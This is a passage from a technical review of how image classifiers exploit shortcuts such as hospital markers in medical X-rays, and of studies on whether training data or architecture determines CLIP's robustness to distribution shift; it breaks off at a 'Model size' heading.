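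The network trained on both hospitals also had the highest score in Indiana, at 0.815, so pooling the data may have helped. But the Indiana collection has only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the score's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The pooled test clearly overstated how well the network would work at a new hospital, but it is less clear whether pooling helped or harmed its performance there.

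### Recognising the hospital and using it

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95 per cent of new X-rays from NIH, 99.98 per cent of those from Mount Sinai and 95.59 per cent of those from Indiana. The metal markers were a strong cue, but the network could identify the hospital system without them. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough alone for the network to identify NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty.

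As with the dataset-naming networks, this shows only that the cue is available. To test whether a pneumonia detector would use it, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column gives the AUC of a model that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone, calculated with the formula above.

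| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH (%) | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 and 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 and 9.9 | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on new X-rays from the same hospitals. This happened whichever hospital had the higher pneumonia rate, so a peculiarity of Mount Sinai's pneumonia cases can't explain it. All four networks trained on unequal rates did significantly worse on X-rays from Indiana than on new ones from the hospitals they were trained on, while the network trained on equal rates did about the same on both.

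The rise in the internal scores is better supported than the apparent fall in the Indiana scores as the rates become more unequal. The Indiana scores are based on 39 cases, and their confidence intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 for equal rates and 0.552 to 0.730 for the first row).

### COVID-19 detectors trained on two sources

In 2020, many researchers built COVID-19 detectors by taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. An image's source then predicts the diagnosis perfectly, so a network can get every training image right by learning to tell the collections apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this worst-case confounding. A confounder is a factor, such as the hospital, that is linked to both the image's appearance and the diagnosis.

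The researchers built their dataset in the usual way, taking 408 positive X-rays from a public collection gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They trained DenseNet-121 on these, then tested it on held-out X-rays from the same sources and on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. It did well on the first test but lost half of its predictive performance on the second. A news article from the university's Allen School (2021) says accuracy fell by half, which is misleading because the researchers measured AUC, not the share of correct diagnoses.

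Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays had the same problem in reverse. DeGrave and colleagues expected less confounding there, since the positives and negatives came from one region and one research team had published both. But the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

They also checked other explanations for the drop. The performance of simpler models fell as much. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

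Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. To check what affected the network's output, DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays. In one example, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million (a rise of 13.85 in log-odds). Swapping random patches of the same size had a larger effect only about four times in 1,000. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

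These edits are stronger evidence than the maps, because the researchers changed the suspected cue and measured the effect on the answer. But the published examples don't show how often a marker decided the diagnosis. The networks may also have learned some real signs of disease. When the researchers trained a generative network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, it made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 does, but it also changed the markers and borders.

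Other study designs gave similar results. Erukude and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Majeed and others in which heat maps for twelve established architectures often highlighted areas outside the lungs, and sometimes outside the body. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast alone could help separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available dataset compiled by computer scientists, but found no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This suggests that careful collection helps, though the tests covered only those two cues.

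### Predicting beer and refried beans from knees

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. They deliberately chose habits that a knee X-ray should not reveal. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an NIH-funded research project. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a summary from the researchers' own institution, describes the accuracy as surprising. A later article, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, calls the accuracy for refried beans moderate.

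Hill and colleagues attribute the results to confounders such as the X-ray equipment and the clinic, rather than to chance or to information about beans in the knees. Suppose 60 per cent of patients avoid beans at one clinic and 30 per cent at another of the same size. Always answering "eats beans" would be right 55 per cent of the time. A network that recognised the clinic could answer "avoids beans" for the first and "eats beans" for the second, and be right 65 per cent of the time.

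Removing the confounders was only marginally successful. The networks could also identify the year an X-ray was taken. Hill reports that when the researchers prevented a network from learning one cue, it learned another it had not used before. If so, correcting for the known confounders is not enough to show that the remaining accuracy is medically meaningful.

Some of the remaining cues may be facts about the patient. Age, sex and body weight could affect both a person's knees and their diet, so a network that used them would have learned something real about the patient without detecting diet itself. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for finding shortcuts in medical images, cites evidence that the features of radiology models contain demographic information.

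Hill argues that the burden of proof should be much higher when researchers use a network to discover new patterns in medicine. Radiologists already know what pneumonia looks like, so they can check whether a detector is using the lungs. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a supposed new sign of disease, and a good score on held-out X-rays doesn't provide it.

### What a test at another hospital can show

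External validation means testing a model on data from a new institution. It is informative because it can break the link between hospital and disease, which a random split of the original data preserves. If all the test patients come from one new hospital, recognizing the hospital can't help the model rank them.

For the same reason, researchers who pool X-rays from several hospitals should report the AUC within each one. But this does not remove confounders inside a hospital. Zech and colleagues' network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error on the test set. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the files from one had black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1 per cent, compared with 32.8 in the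 emergency department), so the scanner used was correlated with the disease even within one hospital.

As in the tests across photograph collections, a lower score at another hospital can have causes other than a shortcut. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, so "pneumonia" had a slightly different meaning there than at NIH. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, describes a fracture detector that was trained on younger patients and gave many more false alarms in older ones. It may have had too few examples of older bones. Zech and colleagues point out that a score can even rise at a new hospital if the cases there are clearer or the labels better.

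A model can also score well at a new hospital without detecting disease, if that hospital shares the confounder. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled with this condition show the tube. Suppose that at every hospital, the tube appears in 80 per cent of these X-rays and 5 per cent of others. By the earlier formula, a model that detects only tubes would have an AUC of (1 + 0.80 − 0.05) / 2, or 0.875, at all of them. It would still be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

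DeGrave and colleagues found cues of this kind in their own data. At both new and familiar hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. Either cue could help predict COVID-19 if it was linked to infection in both places. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. This estimate is rough because it assumes that shortcuts caused the whole drop in performance between hospitals, and they did not measure how much the shared cues contributed to the performance that remained.

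A model's performance at one external hospital is also weak evidence of how it will perform at the next, as *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns, and many studies don't test even one. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* cites a 2025 review of 44 studies on detecting Alzheimer's disease, of which 15.9 per cent reported external validation and 79.5 per cent did not control for confounders. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, 18.8 per cent of studies had an external test.

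### Newer models at new sites

Recent models still tend to lose accuracy on data from new sources. All six radiology models in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* did at least slightly worse on outside data, and the largest losses were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients that a model correctly clears. Six models are too few to estimate a typical loss. The loss can be severe in other fields. When *NeuroPlast* tested a skin-cancer classifier on images from Barcelona, the classifier's accuracy fell from 81.7 per cent on its original dataset to 65.2 per cent, and the share of melanomas it found fell from 45.2 to 18.6 per cent.

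Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 concerns pathology, where doctors examine stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories differ in their stains and scanners. Researchers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many images, and adapt it to a particular task. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of these models and found that their features predicted the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. The centre also affected the diagnosis, because images of another class from the same centre tended to cause the mistakes of classifiers built on these features.

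Training on more images seems to help somewhat. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 pathology models by Kömen and others. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692), but none was fully robust. More data doesn't guarantee robustness for X-rays either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which instead proposes software that checks a collection for problems before training. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) used a new measure of robustness to compare 20 models, which ranked in nearly the same order on three benchmarks. Some models therefore seem consistently less sensitive to the medical centre than others.

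### Attempts to remove the hospital's influence

The simplest remedy is to collect better data. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases. The pneumonia experiment shows that this is necessary but not enough. NIH and Mount Sinai each contributed both kinds, but the network could still exploit the difference between their pneumonia rates. The gap between the internal and external scores nearly disappeared only when the rates were equal.

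Correcting the images afterwards has had mixed results. Kömen and others tried adjusting the colours of pathology slides to a common standard and statistically removing differences between centres from the features. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, the two together did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) instead trains foundation models further on matched images that differ in stain or scanner, and reports gains in robustness and performance on later tasks. The matched images give the network direct examples of what to ignore, but someone has to produce them.

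*Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained networks on unlabelled images from several sites. It then froze the features, trained a pneumonia classifier on labelled images from one site and tested it on others. Using several sites in the first stage raised the AUC by about 0.095 when the test site was not used in training. The study used the NIH, CheXpert and RSNA collections. If the RSNA images are those from the RSNA pneumonia challenge, they also came from NIH, and the test sites were less independent than they appear.

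The same study also trained features so that a second program could not identify the site from them. This reduced the information about the site but did not reliably improve diagnosis at new sites, possibly because site and disease are linked in the training data, so removing all information about the site can also remove evidence of the disease. In the worst case, all the positives come from one source and the site and disease labels are identical. DeGrave and colleagues point out that methods of this kind cannot work in that case.

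*RoentMod* edits X-rays to add a single disease. When it added a disease to normal X-rays, existing models also raised their estimates for other diseases. The models may rely on diseases occurring together, but some diseases also look alike, and the editing may have changed more than intended. A model retrained on edited images to correct this problem still raised its estimate for pneumonia when the software added only fluid in the lungs.

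## Whether the dataset or the architecture decides robustness

The same ResNet-50 architecture relied more on shape when trained on restyled pictures, and relied on compression when compression was correlated with class in its training images. These results don't show that architecture is unimportant, or that a different collection of ordinary photographs would make a classifier more robust. Researchers have studied these questions most closely with CLIP, because OpenAI's first CLIP models lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture than earlier classifiers did.

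### Effective robustness

A classifier that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on unusual ones too, which makes robustness hard to measure. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that scores 80 per cent on an ordinary test and 75 on a shifted one, and another that scores 90 and 76. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but its score drops by 14 points between the two tests, while the first model's drops by 5.

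They therefore compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. The accuracies of standard models on old and new images lie close to a line, as Recht and colleagues found. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

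Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so a model with 75 per cent on ImageNet should get about 63 on ImageNetV2. If it gets 69 instead, its effective robustness is 6 points. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP did about this well, losing only 6 points on ImageNetV2.

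Researchers fit the line after converting each accuracy $x$ to $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. Like the probit scale, the logit scale stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent.

A model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes scores 0.1 per cent on both the original and shifted tests, so its accuracy does not drop. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is how much a technique changes a model's accuracy on the shifted test. Adversarial training, for example, trains a network on images that an algorithm has altered to fool it. On a test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

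### What helped across 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 standard models, 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more than the usual 1.2 million ImageNet pictures.

The standard models ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNet, yet their ordinary accuracy explained nearly all the variation in their scores on ImageNetV2 and 95 per cent of it on ObjectNet. Better architectures raised ordinary accuracy and these scores together but added little effective robustness. Most of the special techniques didn't help on these photographs either. Many of them protected models against digital noise and blur, but effective robustness to such damage had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

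Extra training data was the main exception, though the gains were small and inconsistent. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and some models trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. An EfficientNet trained with JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images, had 1.1, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection had −0.23. Those two models differ in design, size and training method, so the collection alone doesn't determine effective robustness.

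Taori and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as 1/32 of the dataset, and on subsets with fewer classes. These models were less accurate but stayed on the same line. More images of the same kind therefore seem to move a model along the line, not above it. They caution that this result covers only datasets smaller than ImageNet, and that size might begin to affect robustness once ordinary accuracy has nearly stopped rising.

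On artwork, some training techniques also improve robustness. Extra data gave as much as 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, while DeepAugment and AugMix, which alter ordinary ImageNet pictures during training, together gave 11.2. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 and was 5.7 points more accurate on the artwork than its ordinary counterpart. The finding that only data help thus depends on which kind of shift researchers test. Taori and colleagues report that Djolonga and others tested 40 models on the same natural shifts at about the same time and reached similar conclusions overall.

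### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

CLIP trains two networks together. One turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a caption. Training uses a contrastive loss, which is low when an image's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the user gives the text network a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt is closest to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the dataset it is tested on.

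CLIP therefore differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in many ways at once. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness:

- the number of training images, 400 million for OpenAI's models
- the kinds of image in the training set
- the use of captions instead of labels during training
- the use of written prompts during testing
- the contrastive loss

They left out architecture because Radford and colleagues, who created CLIP, had reported in 2021 that neither its architecture nor its size affected its robustness.

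The evidence for ruling out the number of images as the cause of CLIP's robustness comes from the experiments with subsets of ImageNet. This is the weakest step in the argument, because those experiments stopped at 1.2 million images and CLIP was trained on more than 300 times as many.

#### The same pictures with captions or labels

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and reliable labels. Many of ImageNet's images came from Flickr, and a 2011 release of the full collection lists their web addresses. The researchers used those addresses to retrieve the original titles, descriptions and tags, then kept only images that were in the standard ImageNet training set. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, and the text contains the class name for 94 per cent of them.

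They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network on the captions, and a ResNet-50 classifier on the labels of the same pictures. Both kinds of model lay on roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. If captions made a model robust, at least one of the models trained on them should have been above the line.

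The best model trained on the original captions got only 31.5 per cent on ImageNet, so this conclusion assumes that the same relationship holds for much more accurate models. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues tested this in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), using JANuS, a dataset of captioned and labelled images in 100 ImageNet classes. Captions gave no advantage in robustness at any training set size they tried. On those 100 classes, a ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million images with ordinary labels was about as accurate and robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. CLIP can also recognise many other things that the first model never had to learn.

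*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) compares CLIP with models that learn from images alone, training both on the same web data at a much larger scale, with up to 7 billion weights. The image-only models improved faster as they got more data and weights, and they matched CLIP on standard image benchmarks and on answering questions about pictures. These results suggest that differences in training data explain much of the advantage researchers had credited to language, although the tests don't measure effective robustness.

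#### Different pictures and almost no language

Fang and colleagues then removed most of the language from a dataset used to train a robust CLIP model, 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs from YFCC. They first trained a vision transformer on the images alone with SimCLR. To get labels, they searched each caption for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million photographs whose captions matched exactly one class. They fine-tuned the network on these as an ordinary classifier.

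This model scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 37.9 for a CLIP model with the same architecture trained on all the photographs and captions. On the shifted tests, it averaged 18.8 per cent and the CLIP model 19.9. The two had similar effective robustness, and models trained on YFCC had more than those trained on ImageNet. The first model's labels still came from captions, but matching words requires no language model.

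The remaining possible causes, prompts and contrastive training, were easier to test. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of prompts, some with random words around the class name. A few raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Models trained on ImageNet with SimCLR and other contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness.

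Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training images. They attribute this to the greater diversity of those images, but that explanation goes beyond what they tested, because YFCC differs from ImageNet in many other ways. For instance, its pictures did not go through ImageNet's picture-by-picture selection.

A common summary of this work, that data matter and architecture does not, combines four claims whose evidence varies widely in strength. These are that data determine a model's accuracy, that data determine its effective robustness, that the diversity of the data matters more than the amount, and that architecture does not matter.

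### Data and ordinary accuracy

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a contest to find the best training set for a fixed model, training program and amount of computation. Machine-learning contests normally give everyone the same data and have them compete to build the best model. In one part of DataComp, entrants select from 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions from Common Crawl. The organisers then train a CLIP model on each selection and test it on 38 tasks.

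The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP models trained on different datasets. ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g are vision transformers of increasing size. Gadre and colleagues selected the data in DataComp-1B themselves.

| Training set | Pairs (billions) | Model | Computation, relative to ViT-L | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.4 | ViT-L | 1 | 72.8 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 | ViT-L | 1 | 73.1 |
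| OpenAI's | 0.4 | ViT-L | 1 | 75.5 |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 | ViT-L | 1 | 79.2 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 | ViT-H | 6 | 78.0 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 | ViT-g | 9 | 78.5 |

With the model and computation fixed, the choice of data changed accuracy by more than 6 points. Dataset size accounted for little of this, since LAION-2B is nearly six times the size of LAION-400M but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Both models trained on 13 billion examples in total, though, so the one using LAION-400M repeated its pairs more often. Filtering had a larger effect, with the best selection from the pool giving an accuracy 6.9 points higher than the whole pool.

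Some of that gain may come from making the training set more like the test set. Gadre and colleagues selected images partly by their resemblance to ImageNet's, which should help particularly on ImageNet. They had already removed near-duplicates of test images, about 3 per cent of everything they downloaded, so the gain shouldn't come from training on copies of those images.

Data have a large effect on accuracy, but so do the model's design, its size and the length of training. In the table, replacing ViT-L with the larger ViT-H on LAION-2B and training it for longer raised accuracy by 4.9 points, almost as much as switching ViT-L to DataComp-1B. Salaudeen and Hardt's nine architectures also differed widely in accuracy after training on the same ImageNot pictures.

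### Data and effective robustness

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP with the same ResNet-50 image network on six collections of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each. The collections came from Flickr (YFCC), Common Crawl (LAION), Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo agency Shutterstock, and other web pages (CC). For each collection, the researchers drew a line showing how accuracy on a shifted test rises with accuracy on ImageNet.

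The lines for the six collections were nearly the same on ImageNetV2 but differed considerably on the other tests. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, Reddit gave the best on ObjectNet, and LAION, CC and Shutterstock did much better than the rest on artwork. Changing only the training images therefore changed effective robustness, which supports Fang and colleagues, but how robust a model was also depended on the test.

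#### Changing the reference test

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) object to how these studies measure robustness. Effective robustness is relative to accuracy on ImageNet, whose pictures are familiar to a model trained on ImageNet but somewhat unfamiliar to one trained on web images.

Suppose one model is trained on ImageNet and another on images from the web. The ImageNet model scores 70 per cent on ImageNet and 50 on held-out web images, while the web model scores 50 on ImageNet and 70 on the web images. Both score 60 on a new set of photographs. If ImageNet is the reference, the web model seems much more robust, because it gains 10 points on the new photographs while the ImageNet model loses 10. If the web images are the reference, the ImageNet model gains 10 points and seems much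 more robust.

Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They tested models trained on ImageNet and on YFCC, with ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models mostly seemed more robust, and with held-out YFCC images as the reference, the ImageNet models did. To avoid favouring either group, they predicted shifted accuracy from both reference tests at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two, the prediction is

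$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

where $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ are constants that fit the models as closely as possible. The models now lie near a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is the height above the plane. The table gives the average for 14 CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION pairs.

| Shifted test | Effective robustness, ImageNet as reference | Effective robustness, ImageNet and LAION as references |
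|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R (artwork) | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| Sketches | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The apparent advantage mostly disappears. For models trained on YFCC, it shrinks from 2.59 points to 0.77. Shi and colleagues fitted the plane partly to these models, which makes a small remainder more likely, but they also tested public LAION models that they had not used in the fit. Their average advantage fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, although 7.49 points remained on artwork. A few models that combined CLIP with other training methods kept more of their advantage. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about those models because their training distribution is unclear.

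This does not contradict the finding that CLIP's advantage comes from its images. Accuracy on held-out LAION images is a result of training on LAION, so including it in the prediction removes much of the effect that Fang and colleagues wanted to explain. The disagreement is over what to call that effect. At a given ImageNet accuracy, web-trained models do better on sketches because of their training data. But Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the models are better only at pictures like those they trained on, and that an ImageNet test underestimates this ability.

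#### Sketches on the web

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images probably includes many drawings, so if a network trained on it recognises a sketch of a dog, that is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of picture. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it is unclear whether the usual distribution-shift tests are still unfamiliar to models trained on such large collections.

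The pattern of gains fits this explanation. The LAION models' advantage was largest on artwork and sketches, which ImageNet mostly lacks, and smallest on ImageNetV2, whose photographs are like ImageNet's. Among the training collections Nguyen and colleagues compared, the best for sketches came from Shutterstock, which sells illustrations as well as photographs. The best for ObjectNet's household objects came from Reddit forums selected for photographs that mostly don't show people. These matches are suggestive, but the collections differ in many other ways.

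Removing copies of the test images does not remove this advantage. Gadre and colleagues' filter looks for near-duplicates, so it would discard a copy of a test sketch of a dog but keep a thousand other dog sketches. A more direct test is to remove all drawings from a web collection, retrain the same model and measure how much its accuracy on sketches falls.

### Diversity and the amount of data

On artwork and sketches, making the training data more diverse by combining two collections did not make CLIP more robust than training on the better collection alone. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, then compared it with models trained on 15 million pairs from either one. The line for the mixture lay between the lines for the two collections, and it moved smoothly from one to the other as they changed the proportions. Using all 30 million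 pairs gave almost the same line as the mixture of 15 million.

The mixture contained a wider range of images than either collection alone, but models trained on it were less robust than those trained on the better of the two. For these tests, having the right images mattered more than having more kinds of them. The line also did not change at 30 million pairs, which supports the view that the amount of data has little effect on effective robustness when the distribution stays the same. This extends the evidence from subsets of ImageNet to a collection about 25 times the size of ImageNet, though still far smaller than CLIP's 400 million pairs.

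Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about quantity in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023). They studied pre-training, in which a network learns from one large dataset before researchers fine-tune it on another. They fine-tuned every network on the same camera-trap pictures of 182 animal species. Like Beery and colleagues, they then tested each network on new pictures from familiar and unfamiliar cameras.

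Networks that had first trained on ImageNet lost much less at the new cameras than networks that had trained only on the camera-trap pictures. Ramanujan and colleagues then varied the pre-training data to find out why:

- With fewer pre-training images, effective robustness fell. Even so, 25,000 images gave a clear benefit, and 5,000 gave almost none.
- With 60,000 images in total, it made no difference whether they came from many classes with few images each or from fewer classes with more images each.
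- With broader labels, such as "dog" for every breed, they used 4, 8 or 12 narrower classes to make up each label. The number had no effect.
- Pre-training on ImageNet's objects gave the same effective robustness as pre-training on its animals, although the final task involved only animals.

Pre-training on artificial fractal patterns helped the networks less than pre-training on the same number of photographs, while 150,000 realistic generated pictures helped about as much as photographs. But among natural images, the number mattered much more than the variety.

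This result need not conflict with the experiments in which smaller training sets left effective robustness unchanged, because the two kinds of experiment vary different things. Taori and colleagues changed the amount of data from the same distribution as the ordinary test, which raises or lowers scores on the ordinary and shifted tests together. Ramanujan and colleagues kept the camera-trap pictures the same and changed the amount of pretraining on other images. A network with more pretraining may need to rely less on the backgrounds of the training cameras, though the researchers did not test that explanation directly.

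They also used only one final task for most of their experiments, and they report that pre-training does not have the same benefit on some others, including a set of satellite images. Even the least diverse sets they tried were quite varied, and they note that repeating a single image would do harm.

The claim that diversity matters more than size is not well supported. Adding a second source diluted robustness in one set of experiments, and variety had almost no effect in the other. There is much better evidence that some collections help more than others on a particular test, and that adding more images from the same source helps less than switching to a better one.

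### Architecture under matched data

If architecture didn't matter, two designs trained on the same images should have the same effective robustness. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) compared a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, with a vision transformer of about the same size. They compared one pair trained on ImageNet's labels and another trained with CLIP's method on LAION-400M. The models in each pair had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet, at 85.5 per cent for both supervised models and about 67 per cent for both CLIP models. This makes the comparison of architectures unusually fair, although Vishniakov and colleagues used already trained models and could not control every detail of the data.

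Across seven altered or replacement versions of the ImageNet test, the two architectures did about equally well on average. Training made a larger difference. The CLIP models did better on artwork and sketches, while the models trained on labels did better on most of the other tests, as expected from their much higher accuracy on ImageNet.

Vishniakov and colleagues also compared the models on ImageNet-X, whose pictures are annotated for features such as unusual poses and lighting. They divided a model's error rate on each kind of unusual picture by its overall error rate. The ratio was generally lower for the CLIP models, but it favours models that make many mistakes. If a model trained on labels misclassifies 29 per cent of pictures with an unusual texture and 14.5 per cent overall, its ratio is 2. A CLIP model that misclassifies half of those pictures and a third overall has a ratio of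 only 1.5. The ratios were mostly similar for ConvNeXt and the transformer, which are safer to compare because their overall error rates are almost the same.

Two models with the same average can have different weaknesses. The transformers relied more on shape in the cue-conflict test, though the difference was much smaller between the two CLIP models. ConvNeXt did better on nearly every kind of change in a set of computer-generated images.

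#### Varying the design and the data together

Feuer and colleagues trained both a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on several sets of images, so their results can be used to compare the effects of data and architecture. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and average accuracy on four shifted tests. JANuS combines ImageNet pictures with images from Open Images, LAION and YFCC.

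| Training images | ResNet-50, ordinary (%) | ResNet-50, shifted (%) | Transformer, ordinary (%) | Transformer, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes, 0.12 million | 87.0 | 42.4 | 71.3 | 25.6 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes, 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 | 94.2 | 47.4 |
| JANuS, about 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 | 82.3 | 46.4 |
| JANuS and more of YFCC, about 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 | 87.8 | 57.6 |

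Training the ResNet-50 on JANuS instead of the full ImageNet lowered its ordinary accuracy by 4.8 points but raised its accuracy under distribution shift by 15 points. The two datasets have about the same number of images, so this is strong evidence that the choice of data affects effective robustness. However, JANuS has many more images of the 100 classes in the test, so the datasets differ in more than their sources.

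The transformer scored lower than the ResNet-50 on the shifted tests in every row, but it also scored lower on ordinary pictures, so its lower shifted scores don't necessarily mean lower effective robustness. The two were closest in ordinary accuracy when both trained on the full ImageNet, where their shifted accuracy differed by only 3.1 points. The transformer trained on 2.4 million images was about as accurate on ordinary pictures as the ResNet-50 trained on 0.12 million, but 15 points more accurate on the shifted tests, so in this case the difference in data mattered more than the difference in design.

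Feuer and colleagues nevertheless argue that architecture can matter a great deal. They compare VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, with VOLO, a newer transformer with a modified attention mechanism. Both were trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. Averaged over the four shifted tests, VOLO scored about 68 per cent and VGG-16 about 37. Feuer and colleagues report that this gain was out of proportion to the gain in ordinary accuracy. They also found that some recent models do not lie on Taori and colleagues' line, even when trained on the same data.

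One of the four tests, ImageNet-A, exaggerates the difference because it consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models worse than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while better ones gain at least 8 points on it for every extra point on ImageNet. Without ImageNet-A, the averages are about 67 and 42, still a large gap. But their makers had trained these models in different ways, so some of the gap may come from better training methods. For instance, modern training greatly changed how much a ResNet-50 relied on local shape, without any change to its architecture.

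#### Model size

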